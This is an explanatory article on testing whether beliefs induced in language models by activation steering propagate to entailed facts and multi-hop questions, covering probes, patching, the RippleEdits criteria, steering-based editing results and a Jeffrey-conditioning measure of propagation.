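# Testing whether a steered belief propagates to its logical consequences and multi-hop questions

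## What does it mean for a steered belief to propagate?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. As it runs, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are the intermediate results of its computation. Researchers can read and change these numbers. Steering means changing activations during a run while leaving the model's weights (its permanent parameters) alone. Researchers can use steering to make a model treat a chosen statement, called the target proposition, as true or as false.

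A person who came to think that the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome would also place it in Italy and stop looking for it on a trip to Paris. Similarly, a steered belief propagates in a model when the model's answers about other propositions shift as they should if the target belief has changed. "Belief" is a working label here for a state that carries a proposition and guides the model's answers and inferences. Philosophers disagree about how demanding the criteria for belief should be, and the label is not meant to settle that disagreement.

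### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of typically a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 48 in Gemma 3 12B. Each layer has an attention part, which brings information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time and does much of the factual recall. Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the process as a running sum. In symbols:

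h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ, a_ℓ is what attention adds, and m_ℓ is what the MLP adds. This running sum is the residual stream. The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last position, after the last layer. A researcher can intervene at a given layer and token position, and the change can affect only later layers, at the same position or later ones.

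### Reading, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to activations to detect some property. The simplest kind is a single direction in activation space, a vector w, which scores an activation h by the dot product w·h. To build a probe for truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran LLaMA-2 models on simple statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. They subtracted the average activation for the false statements from the average for the true ones to get a truth direction. If this direction works as intended, the model's residual stream at the full stop of "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." will score low along it.

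Steering adds a vector to the residual stream:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position, v is the steering vector, α sets the strength of the push, and h' is the vector that the rest of the model receives in place of h. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The vector v can be a truth direction, which researchers add at the tokens of a statement in the prompt to shift that statement towards "true". It can also carry particular content, for instance when it is the average activation on texts that put the tower in Rome minus the average on texts that put it in Paris. A larger α usually moves the target answer further, but it also disturbs the model's other behavior more. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compare steering vectors only at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral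 text by the same amount.

Activation patching replaces h with an activation from another run. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and then the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They saved the residual stream from the Toronto run and pasted it into the Chicago run at one layer and one position. They then let the remaining layers run and measured how far the balance between "TRUE" and "FALSE" had moved. They repeated this at every layer and position to map where the swap mattered. In LLaMA-2-13B, it mattered at the city's name, at the end of the statement with its full stop, and at the final position, where the answer forms. But a patch can carry over more than the experimenter wants. An activation from a sentence about the Colosseum, pasted in at the word "Tower", would carry over Rome as the location, and perhaps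 the Colosseum's age and height too.

### The Eiffel Tower in Rome

The standard example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) altered the weights of the model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They used knowledge editing, not steering, but the proposition suits both. It is plainly false, so any acceptance of it must come from the intervention, and many other facts depend on where the tower is. Suppose a researcher has steered a model towards "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and now asks it the following questions.

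| Kind of question | Question | Answer if in Paris | Answer if in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Which city is the Eiffel Tower in? | Paris | Rome |
| Paraphrase | To visit the Eiffel Tower, where should I fly? | Paris | Rome |
| Negation | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is not in Rome. | True | False |
| Entailed fact | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is in Italy. | False | True |
| Two-hop | What is the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands? | Euro | Euro |
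| Two-hop | Who heads the government of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands? | France's prime minister | Italy's prime minister |
| Should stay fixed | How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | About 330 metres | About 330 metres |
| Unrelated | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | Au | Au |

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" entails "The Eiffel Tower is in Italy" only when combined with the fact that Rome is in Italy, which the model has to supply. Most entailments that researchers test depend on background knowledge in this way.

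A multi-hop question requires the model to chain two or more facts. To name the head of government, the model has to get from the tower to a country and from the country to a person. The country appears nowhere in the question, and it is the bridge entity: France before steering, Italy after it if the steering has propagated. (A strict count would add a hop, from Rome to Italy. The usual practice is to call this a two-hop question anyway.)

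Unlike the question about the government, the currency question cannot show propagation. France and Italy both use the euro, so a model gives the same answer whether it has accepted the new location or ignored it. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, screened out such questions in their tests of planted facts, one of which is that the BBC developed macOS. They kept a follow-up question only if the true fact and the planted fact lead to different answers, and dropped it if its answer appeared in the text that planted the fact. They also asked each model for the second fact separately and discarded the question if the model refused or hedged. The Eiffel Tower test needs this check too, because if a model cannot name Italy's prime minister when asked directly, its failure on the two-hop question doesn't show whether it accepted the tower's new location.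 For most planted facts, 11 of their 21 question templates passed the screening.

The questions about height and gold are controls. Their answers should not change, so any change counts against the intervention. Height is the more sensitive control, because a poorly targeted vector that changes the tower's location may well distort other facts about the tower long before it affects the model's answers about chemistry. It is not always clear which facts should stay fixed. For example, if the tower is in Rome, it is unclear whether Paris still commissioned it for the fair of 1889. Researchers who study the ripple effects of knowledge edits have drawn up six criteria for sorting such cases, but the tower's height should stay fixed under any sensible reading.

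### Why the direct question is not enough

Testing only the first row of the table is not enough to show that a steered belief propagates, and neither is using a probe, without asking any questions, to check whether the model now represents the proposition as true.

A probe can detect information in a model's activations that plays no part in what the model goes on to do. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into many separate features. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's True/False output responded to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features common to both rankings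 flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The contrast was smaller when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds (10.5 per cent against 5.9), so features outside the overlap do have some effect, but most of what this probe picked up had little to do with how the model answered.

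Sadeghi and Becker studied the same gap by steering models. In three models from different families, the direction that best distinguished true answers from false ones was not the direction that best pushed the model towards true answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case. A linear readout recovered the truth from activations perfectly, but small pushes along the same direction had no effect in two of the models. One of those models answered none of 1,000 trials truthfully at any steering strength. It had answered none truthfully before steering either, so the test could have detected only an increase, which is what one would hope to see if the model were using the direction.

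When a model's answer to the direct question changes, the reason is still in doubt. Meng and colleagues distinguished knowing a fact from merely saying the words. In an experiment on GPT-2 XL, they copied activations from a sentence about the footballer Megan Rapinoe into one about the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, and the model's prediction for O'Neal's sport changed to soccer. The copying worked at the last token of the name and also much later, just before the output. They hypothesized that the early site retrieves knowledge about the person, while the late site only selects a word. If that is right, intervening at the late site produces the desired answer without changing anything the model could reason from.

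The table shows how the effects of such shortcuts differ from those of a change of belief. A vector that simply makes the word "Rome" more likely passes the direct question and the paraphrase, but it also makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, which is why Meng and colleagues tested neighbouring landmarks. A vector that makes the model more inclined to say "true" produces the right answer on the entailed fact and the wrong one on the negation. A vector that strengthens the association between the tower and Rome is harder to distinguish from a change of belief. Marks and Tegmark raised this possibility for their own probes. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that tracks association will look like a truth probe until someone tests it on sentences with "not" in them. At one of the layers they examined in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along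 one axis, and the negated versions separated along another, roughly perpendicular to it. The two axes lined up only in later layers. A vector built from affirmative sentences alone may therefore not have the intended effect on negated ones.

Consequences that played no part in building the vector are harder to produce by accident. Ho and colleagues call giving the planted answer to the question one has optimised for "weak evidence that the model has adopted the fact". If the vector was built from sentences about the tower and Rome, those sentences didn't mention prime ministers, so the model has to combine the new location with something it already knew to get the prime minister right.

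A vector that makes everything Italian more likely could still produce the expected answer to the two-hop question, because it could raise the probability of the Italian prime minister's name along with pasta and the Colosseum. The two-hop question is therefore convincing only alongside a matched question about a landmark the steering was not meant to move, such as who heads the government of the country where the Louvre stands. If the model names Italy's prime minister in both cases, its answer about the tower is not evidence that the steered belief propagated.

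A model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether a steered belief has propagated. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) categorizes the reasoning that models write after steering has changed their final answer. In one category, non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow from them. If a model writes that the tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, then concludes that the tower's country is Italy, steering has changed its answer but not its premises. In another category, confabulation, the model invents a false premise that supports the steered answer. But when the target proposition is false, a model that reasons from the steered belief will also state a false premise. The text alone does not show whether a model that writes "The tower is in Rome, so it is in Italy" reasoned from the steered belief or found a justification for an answer that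 was already fixed.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, offer a criterion that does not depend on the written reasoning. An intervention has changed the model's state, and not just its answer, only if later steps of the computation use the altered value as that kind of value. For the tower, this means that the model should answer "Rome" when asked for the country's capital, name Italy's prime minister when asked for the prime minister, and answer "Italian" when asked for the official language. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, apply a similar idea to pairs of sentences. They shift a premise along a truth direction and measure whether the statements it supports shift too.

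The Eiffel Tower example shows how much depends on which consequences one tests. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J to place the tower in Rome, they asked how to get there from Berlin, and the model recommended a train to Rome. Asked what stood across from the tower, it named the Vatican. A forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, tested the same edit on GPT-2 with prompts that left out the tower's name. When asked about a famous tower in Rome, the model wrote about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris still produced the Eiffel Tower. The post used only a few informal prompts on what is now a very old model, and both tests edited weights, not activations. Still, the results show a change that spreads convincingly from the tower to its location but hardly at all in the other direction.

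Mixed results like these raise two questions. The first is how often steering a proposition changes its consequences coherently, so that the answers that should change do and the rest stay the same. The second is what partial propagation reveals about how the model stores facts. Suppose a steered model places the tower in Rome but still names France's prime minister as the leader of the tower's country. The model may store the tower's city and country as separate facts, and the intervention may have reached only one of them. It may instead store a single fact but have looked it up before the intervention took effect. Or the vector may have changed only the choice of the word "Rome" without affecting the stored fact.

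## Which consequences should be tested?

Researchers who test how far a changed fact spreads usually take their list of consequences from RippleEdits, a knowledge-editing benchmark that Cohen, Biran and colleagues presented in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, first posted in July 2023. At the time, most tests of an edit covered only paraphrases of the new fact and a sample of unrelated facts that should have stayed the same.

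### The six criteria

RippleEdits treats a fact as a triplet (e, r, o), made up of a subject e, a relation r and an object o, as in (Eiffel Tower, city, Paris). An edit swaps the object for a new one, o*:

(e, r, o) → (e, r, o*)

Some relations allow several objects at once. A person can have several siblings, for example, so an edit to that relation adds o* to the existing ones. The ripple effect is the set of all triplets that the model would then have to add, change or delete, and Cohen and colleagues call the size of this set the severity of the edit. Moving Rome to France would be a severe edit, because it changes the country of the Colosseum, the language people speak in Rome and much else. The paper's running example, which gives the musician Prince a false sibling named Nicholas Carminowe, changes far less. Nobody could write out the whole set for a severe edit, so the benchmark samples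 facts within two hops of the edit's subject or object and sorts them by six criteria.

Logical generalization covers facts that follow from a relation's logical properties. "Sibling" is symmetric, so (e, sibling, o*) implies (o*, sibling, e). If an edit makes Carminowe Prince's sibling, the edited model should also name Prince as Carminowe's sibling. "Location" is transitive, so if e is in o* and o* is in z, then e is in z.

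Compositionality I joins the edited fact to a second fact about the new object:

(e, r, o*) and (o*, r′, z*) give (e, r then r′, z*)

Asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, the model should give Carminowe's profession. Compositionality II joins the edited fact to a fact about some other subject, e′, that leads to e:

(e′, r′, e) and (e, r, o*) give (e′, r′ then r, o*)

If Prince's sibling is now Carminowe, then so is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, because Prince founded that label. Subject aliasing is simpler. If e′ is another name for e, then (e′, r, o*) should also hold. For example, "Prince Roger Nelson" should have the same new sibling as "Prince".

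The remaining two criteria concern facts that the edit should not change. Preservation applies when a relation allows several objects. For example, Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister after an edit adds Carminowe as his sibling. Relation specificity checks other relations of the same subject. In the paper's example, the edit should not change who Prince's mother is.

That last example shows how much judgement the sorting requires. Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and colleagues give a rule that siblings share a mother. By that rule, Carminowe's mother should also become Prince's. Either answer is defensible, since the two might be half-siblings, but whoever writes the test has to choose one before scoring, and a model that chose the other would lose the point.

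### How the benchmark works

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database of triplets. Cohen and colleagues used only 54 relations. For each one, they wrote by hand a sentence template, a list of the relations that depend on it, and a rule for working out the new value of each dependent relation. The list for "mother" includes sibling, aunt and uncle. Questions about logical generalization use the relations on the list, and questions about relation specificity use relations that aren't on it. The compositional questions don't need these rules. Any recorded fact about the new object can become a question of the first type, and any recorded fact that has the edited subject as its object can become a question of the second type. Each edit comes with 19 to 27 questions on average.

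The edits fall into three subsets. The 2,000 recent edits are facts that changed in Wikidata during the 250 days after July 2022, and represent news that a model has missed. The 1,000 random and 1,000 popular edits are false. Each replaces the true object with another of the same type, such as changing the capital of France from Paris to London. Each subject in the popular subset had one of the 1,000 most viewed Wikipedia pages in at least one month between 2020 and 2022.

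Two filters decide which items count. First, the edit must have succeeded, meaning that the model gives o* when asked directly. Second, the model must have answered the test questions correctly before the edit. For example, it must be able to name the new mother's children before it is asked about someone's new siblings. This second filter serves the same purpose as asking a model separately for Italy's prime minister, and it removes many questions. Only 29 per cent of the questions about recent facts were usable with GPT-2 XL, against 94 per cent of those about popular facts with GPT-3. A drawback of the first filter is that each editing method is tested on a different set of items, namely the edits it managed to make.

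### What the first tests found

Cohen and colleagues tested three weight-editing methods on models that are now several generations old, from GPT-2 XL to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. The methods were ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which was used for the Eiffel Tower edit; MEMIT, which extends ROME to many edits at once; and MEND, which trains a second network to produce the weight changes.

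Average accuracy ranged from 38 to 66 per cent. These averages overstate how well the edits propagated, because a method that changed only the answer to the direct question would still average about 33 per cent, with full marks on preservation and relation specificity and close to zero on the other four criteria. The methods tested missed consequences of the edits and also changed facts that should have stayed the same. On GPT-2 XL, they kept only 34 to 39 per cent of the facts that relation specificity covers, all of which the model had known before the edit.

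Edited models handled aliases well, with at least 86.8 per cent correct in every setting. Results on logical generalization varied widely. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8 per cent on random facts but 5.5 per cent on popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it scored lower on popular facts because a famous subject has many more related facts that need to change.

Later papers disagree about which criterion is the hardest. *ChainEdit* (2025) names logical generalization, while *RIPPLECOT* (2024) says that models do worst on the two compositional types. The original results suggest that the hardest criterion depends on the method. On GPT-2 XL, MEND scored 39 per cent on logical generalization and 17 and 14 per cent on the compositional types. ROME, by contrast, scored about 27 per cent on logical generalization and 38 per cent on each compositional type.

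The method with the best overall scores changes no weights. Cohen and colleagues put the new fact before the question, in a sentence that began "Imagine that". With this prompt, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat its ROME-edited version by 29 points on average. But even with the new fact in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly answered only 31 per cent of the logical generalization questions about popular facts, compared with 86 per cent for compositionality I. In a sample of 100 logical generalization questions, it declined to answer 49.

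Cohen and colleagues also sorted wrong answers by hand, taking 200 failures for each combination of method (ROME or the prompt) and model (three in all). The model gave its old answer in 10 to 32 per cent of them. In the rest it either withheld an answer, with words such as "unknown" or "a mystery", or produced a wrong object or unrelated text. For ROME on LLaMA the split was 20.5 per cent old answers, 45 per cent withheld and 34.5 per cent wrong or unrelated. So a failed ripple test usually means that the edit disturbed the related fact without replacing it with the right one, not that the old belief is intact. A test that records only "correct" and "incorrect" cannot distinguish the two cases.

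### When the new object is the answer, and when it is the bridge

The two compositional criteria look symmetrical and both use two-hop questions, but they differ in what it takes to pass them. In compositionality II, the correct answer is o* itself. For example, the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records is Carminowe, so an intervention that only made the model say "Carminowe" whenever siblings came up would answer correctly. It would also pass the alias questions.

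In compositionality I, the new object o* is the bridge entity, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The answer is a fact about o* that the model learned before the intervention. Repeating "Carminowe" when asked for a profession is wrong, because the second hop has to start from the new sibling. Ho and colleagues used only this type of question when they planted the claim that the BBC developed macOS. One of their questions was when the developer of macOS was founded, and the answer changes from 1976 to 1922 only if the model replaces Apple with the BBC in the chain.

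Compositionality II questions never name the edited subject, so an intervention triggered by the word "Prince" may not be triggered by a question about Paisley Park Records. Failure on these questions can mean that the change is tied to one way of referring to the subject. Failure on Compositionality I can instead mean that the model produces the new object but cannot use it.

A score that pools the criteria can hide a failure on one of them. *PropMEND* (2025), which trains a network to make edits that propagate, groups logical generalization, both compositional types, and aliasing together as "efficacy" questions. A method could score fairly well overall on these while failing every question that has the new object as its bridge.

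### Ripple tests of activation steering

Very little work applies these checks to steering. Two studies do so directly, and both test GPT-2 XL (2019) and Llama 2 7B (2023) on the popular subset.

In the first, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, start from 100 paraphrases of the fact and between 10 and about 50 of its logical implications, such as "The son of the US president is" for an edit that changes the president. They record the model's activations on these prompts, and again with added context that makes the unedited model give the new answers. They then fit a linear map that turns the first cloud of activations into the second:

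h → Ah + b

Here h is the last layer's vector at the last token, and A and b are computed from the means and covariances of the two clouds. A detector applies the map only when a prompt lies close enough to the prompts used for fitting.

Scialanga and colleagues also ran two simpler versions. One adds the difference between a single pair of prompts, where the model is about to produce the old object after the first prompt and the new object after the second. The other adds a constant vector, the difference between the means of the two clouds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two compositional types.

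| Model | Steering method | New object is the answer (compositionality II) | New object is the bridge (compositionality I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | One pair of prompts | 29.2 | 26.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constant vector from paraphrases and implications | 32.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | SAKE | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | One pair of prompts | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Constant vector from paraphrases and implications | 20.6 | 20.8 |
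| Llama 2 7B | SAKE | 27.6 | 44.3 |

With a vector from one pair of prompts, the model did better when the new object was the answer, as one would expect if the vector mostly promotes that object. The version that draws on many paraphrases and on implications did about twice as well on the bridge questions and hardly any better on the others. That looks like propagation, but there is a simpler explanation. The fitting prompts already include implications of the edit, so the vector may carry the answers to questions of that kind. (Implications alone are no guarantee of success. When Scialanga and colleagues gave MEMIT ten of them as extra edits, it scored below ROME on both compositional types and on aliasing.)

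The location of SAKE's edit supports the same conclusion. SAKE changes the vector after the last layer, where only the final choice of word remains, so no later layer can use the new sibling to look up a profession. The fitted map must have supplied whatever SAKE gets right on a bridge question, so these scores do not show the model reasoning from a new belief.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, steer earlier, so later layers can use the change. Their method, MEGA, also fits a map between two sets of activations and includes ten implications per edit, but it acts on the output of attention across a range of layers, 13 to 31 in Llama 2 7B and 31 to 47 in GPT-2 XL. On 120 edits to Llama, the model gave the new fact itself 82 per cent of the time and gave it under an alias 64 per cent of the time. It answered 25 per cent of the questions whose answer is the new object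 and 7 per cent of those where the new object is the bridge. On GPT-2 XL, the same four figures were 80, 64, 45 and 28 per cent. In both models, scores fell as the questions required more than repeating the new object.

The samples behind these results are small. All the compositionality II scores that Cao and colleagues report for GPT-2 XL are multiples of 5 per cent, which would fit a test on about twenty cases. One variant, which steered the MLPs instead of attention, succeeded on only 2 to 5 per cent of edits but scored around 40 per cent on compositionality I and 100 per cent on aliasing. This could happen if the ripple scores cover only successful edits, in which case the aliasing score rests on two to six edits. Results also differ between studies. SAKE's reported score of 44 per cent on bridge questions in Llama fell to 13 per cent when Cao and colleagues ran it on their 120 edits.

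Both methods also depend on the detector. A question about the founder of Paisley Park Records may be too far from the fitting prompts to trigger any steering. If the model then gives its old answer, that is a result of the detector and not evidence about the model's beliefs. Neither study reports results on logical generalization or preservation. Scialanga and colleagues note that reverse relations, such as asking for Carminowe's sibling, would not fit easily into their method.

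Other research on the wider effects of steering mostly concerns behavior. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), for instance, tries to predict whether steering one behavior will amplify or suppress others. Such effects can matter a great deal in practice, but logic does not determine which should occur. It does determine which facts a steered belief entails, so a test of those facts has a right answer that is known in advance.

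### A query set for a steered proposition

The six criteria also apply to steering, with some additions. A fuller set of questions for the proposition "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" might look like this.

| Kind | Question | Answer if in Paris | Answer if in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | France | Italy |
| Compositionality I | Which river runs through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Seine | The Tiber |
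| Compositionality II | In which city did the world's tallest structure stand in 1900? | Paris | Rome |
| Subject aliasing | In which city is La Tour Eiffel? | Paris | Rome |
| Preservation | Name a landmark in Rome other than the Eiffel Tower. | The Colosseum, for example | The Colosseum, for example |
| Relation specificity | Whose company built the Eiffel Tower? | Gustave Eiffel's | Gustave Eiffel's |
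| Negation | True or false: the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris. | False | True |
| Contradiction | True or false: the Eiffel Tower stands beside the Seine. | True | False |
| Probable consequence | Are the guards at the Eiffel Tower more likely to speak French or Italian to each other? | French | Italian |

Preservation has to be tested on the city's landmarks, because a tower stands in only one city and has no other locations to preserve. Rome should keep the landmarks it already had. The river question tests the same kind of chain as the earlier question about the Italian prime minister, but its answer doesn't change with elections. MQuAKE, a benchmark from about the same time as RippleEdits, extends such chains to four hops.

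RippleEdits has no negations or contradictions. All its questions are phrases for the model to complete with the right name, so the model never has to reject anything. A model could pass and still agree, if asked, that the tower is in Rome and also that it is in Paris. Contradiction questions are more important for steering than for weight editing, because weight editing aims to replace one object with another, while steering may only add support for the new proposition without weakening the old one.

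True-or-false questions also need better controls to detect a vector that merely pushes the model towards saying "true". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points out that unrelated trivia questions cannot reveal this bias, because their answers are not "true" or "false". A model with a strong bias towards "true" will still say that the symbol for gold is Au. The controls should therefore use the same true-or-false format, and "false" should be the right answer for about half of the statements that should change and about half of those that should not. "The Louvre is in Rome" and "The Louvre is in Paris" would make a suitable pair.

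Much steering research pushes a proposition towards "false" without supplying a replacement, and the RippleEdits format doesn't suit this case. If the tower is not in Paris, it might be in Rome or Lyon, so "Which river runs through its city?" has no definite answer. "I don't know" is then a correct response, but RippleEdits would score it as a failure. Questions about what the proposition used to support do have clear answers. The model should no longer affirm that the tower stands beside the Seine, and it should assign a lower probability to the tower being in France without ruling it out.

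The researcher also has to decide which tokens to steer. A weight edit applies to every question, while a steering vector acts only at the tokens where the researcher adds it. The question about the tallest structure in 1900 does not contain the words "Eiffel Tower", so it has no tokens at which to add a vector meant for those words. One solution is to state the proposition at the start of every prompt, add the vector there and then ask the question. But the statement itself may change the model's answers, much as "Imagine that" did, so the baseline has to be the same prompt without steering.

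Probable consequences are the largest group and the hardest to write down. For example, if the tower is in Rome, its guards probably speak Italian to each other. RippleEdits leaves such cases out because its hand-written rules have to produce a definite answer from a database. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), a critique that treats editing as belief revision, lists the many unknown consequences of some edits as an open problem for the field. A test can still include cases where it is clear whether the probability should rise or fall. The model should assign a higher probability to the guards speaking Italian after steering than before, and the rules of probability limit how large that increase can reasonably be.

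## How is propagation measured?

### The propagation rate

The simplest measure of propagation is the share of consequence questions that get the correct new answer, counting only cases in which steering changed the answer to the direct question as intended. Suppose steering makes the model place 80 out of 100 landmarks in the intended new city, and each landmark has five consequence questions. If the model gives the correct new answer to 120 of the 400 questions about those 80 landmarks, the propagation rate is 30 per cent. As in RippleEdits, the rate excludes the 20 landmarks for which steering failed, but the researcher should still report them.

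A rate of 30 per cent should be judged against how well the model could have done. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the comparisons for this, although for fine-tuned facts rather than steered ones. Shi trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on false facts, such as that the skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia. The models then answered 213 two-hop questions whose first step leads to the false answer (here, Latvia), such as what the official language of Lipnitskaya's country is. After plain fine-tuning, each model got 30 per cent right.

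Some of these failures are not caused by the new fact. The models knew only 86 to 91 per cent of the second facts, so the first correction is to drop the questions that depend on the rest. The second, larger correction is needed because a model can know both facts and still fail to combine them. Shi therefore also asked the untouched models the same questions about the original facts, and they got 51 to 54 per cent right. About half, rather than 100 per cent, is therefore the fair baseline for the 30 per cent score.

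*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) counts only the multi-hop questions for which a model gets both single facts right. For one held-out group of people, the model could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday, but it always failed when asked for the birthday of the person's friend.

Shi looks only at the chains that the untouched model completed. For Qwen2.5 7B, one of Shi's models, the fine-tuned model also completed 37 per cent of them. Dividing the two models' overall rates, 30 by 54, would give a misleading 56 per cent, because about a third of the fine-tuned model's correct answers came on chains that the untouched model had failed.

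The baseline also varies widely between models. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions on which guessing the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. Without written reasoning, GPT-4 got 9.7 per cent of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent. A propagation rate of 10 per cent would therefore be about as good as possible for a model like GPT-4 but poor for one like Gemini 3 Pro. The baseline must also use the same kind of facts as the propagation test. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to chain two synthetic facts learned in fine-tuning, but could succeed when one was a natural fact.

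Wrong answers should be counted separately by type, as in the RippleEdits study. Shi's results add another type, in which the model gives the bridge itself, such as "Latvia" when asked for a language. This type made up 25 to 56 per cent of fine-tuned models' errors. In these cases, the new fact affected the answer, but the model did not take the second step.

The scoring rule also affects the result. Shi's main score accepts an output if the right answer appears anywhere in it. A stricter score requires the answer in the first clause and rejects any output that names the bridge or the old answer. On Qwen2.5 7B, the stricter rule lowered the fine-tuned model's score from 30 to 15 per cent and the untouched model's from 54 to 35, so both models have to be scored the same way.

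### Expected and observed shifts

A rate counts only answers that change. Steering might greatly raise the probability a model gives to the claim that the guards at the Eiffel Tower speak Italian to each other, but not enough to change its answer. To detect this, the researcher can ask whether the claim is true or false, then divide the model's probability of "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

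Let Q be the target proposition, H a consequence, P the model's probabilities before steering and P' its probabilities after. P(H|Q) is the probability of H on the assumption that Q is true. Any coherent set of probabilities satisfies

P'(H) = P'(H|Q)P'(Q) + P'(H|not-Q)(1 − P'(Q))

Now suppose that steering changes the probability of Q and leaves the conditional probabilities alone. Then

P'(H) = P(H|Q)P'(Q) + P(H|not-Q)(1 − P'(Q))

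This is Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning is the special case in which Q becomes certain. Jeffrey's rule suits steering because it doesn't refer to evidence. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) presents it as a rule for beliefs that change "exogenously", or from outside. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (2013) defines the two-way version only when the initial P(Q) is strictly between 0 and 1.

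Before steering, the same equation holds with P(Q) in place of P'(Q). Subtracting one from the other gives the shift that H should show:

expected shift in H = [P(H|Q) − P(H|not-Q)] · ΔP(Q)

Here ΔP(Q) is P'(Q) − P(Q), and the bracketed term measures how much H depends on Q. The propagation ratio is the observed shift in H divided by the expected shift.

Here is an invented example. Q is "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and H is "The tower's guards speak Italian to each other".

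| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| P(Q) before steering | 0.02 |
| P'(Q) after steering | 0.82 |
| P(H given Q) | 0.90 |
| P(H given not-Q) | 0.05 |
| P(H) before steering | 0.067 |
| Expected shift in H | (0.90 − 0.05) × 0.80 = 0.68 |
| P'(H) after steering | 0.237 |
| Observed shift in H | 0.17 |
| Propagation ratio | 0.17 / 0.68 = 0.25 |

The shift for the guards was a quarter of the expected one, but the propagation rate would not include it because the model would still answer "false". A ratio of 1 would mean full propagation, a negative ratio would mean that H moved the wrong way, and a ratio well above 1 would suggest that the vector pushed H directly. When the expected shift is close to zero, small errors dominate the ratio, so it is better to plot observed against expected shifts for many pairs and fit a slope.

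The conditional probabilities are hard to find. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* avoids this problem by using an invented world. The paper trained a small model on sentences about a world in which, for example, a person's place of education affects their likely occupation, and computed the correct probabilities with a Bayesian model. The formula sums over the possible places of education, as Jeffrey's rule sums over Q and not-Q. After a weight edit, the average error on the edited fact fell from 0.20 to 0.04. On related facts whose answer should have changed, the error rose from 0.34 to 0.59, and the edited model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time.

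Nobody has exact values for the real world. The same paper notes that experts could reasonably disagree about how likely a newly discovered species is to be venomous, given that it is a vertebrate. A practical alternative is to ask the unsteered model about H twice, once after a prompt that states Q and once after a prompt that denies it. The resulting ratio shows whether the model is consistent with itself, not whether it is right about guards.

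A prompt can also change the estimated probability of H when its content has nothing to do with H. Schouten and colleagues replaced premises with unrelated sentences or random characters. These replacements often changed the truth probes' scores for the hypothesis about as much as the real premise did when the probes had been fitted to statements without premises. A researcher who estimates P(H|Q) from a prompt should therefore also put an unrelated sentence in place of Q and check that it hardly changes the probability of H.

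Jeffrey's rule also assumes that steering leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, which *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* (2013) identifies as the basis of the rule. A vector that makes everything more Italian would violate this assumption, since it would make Italian-speaking guards more likely even if the tower were in Paris. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the more philosophical objection that norms about how beliefs should change over time do not yet apply, because editing a model is not a rational process for the model itself. Norms about coherence at a single time do apply, and the first equation above needs only those. A researcher can measure the conditional probabilities again with steering switched on and check whether that equation holds. If it does and Jeffrey's rule fails, the steered model is coherent but the vector changed more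 than just Q.

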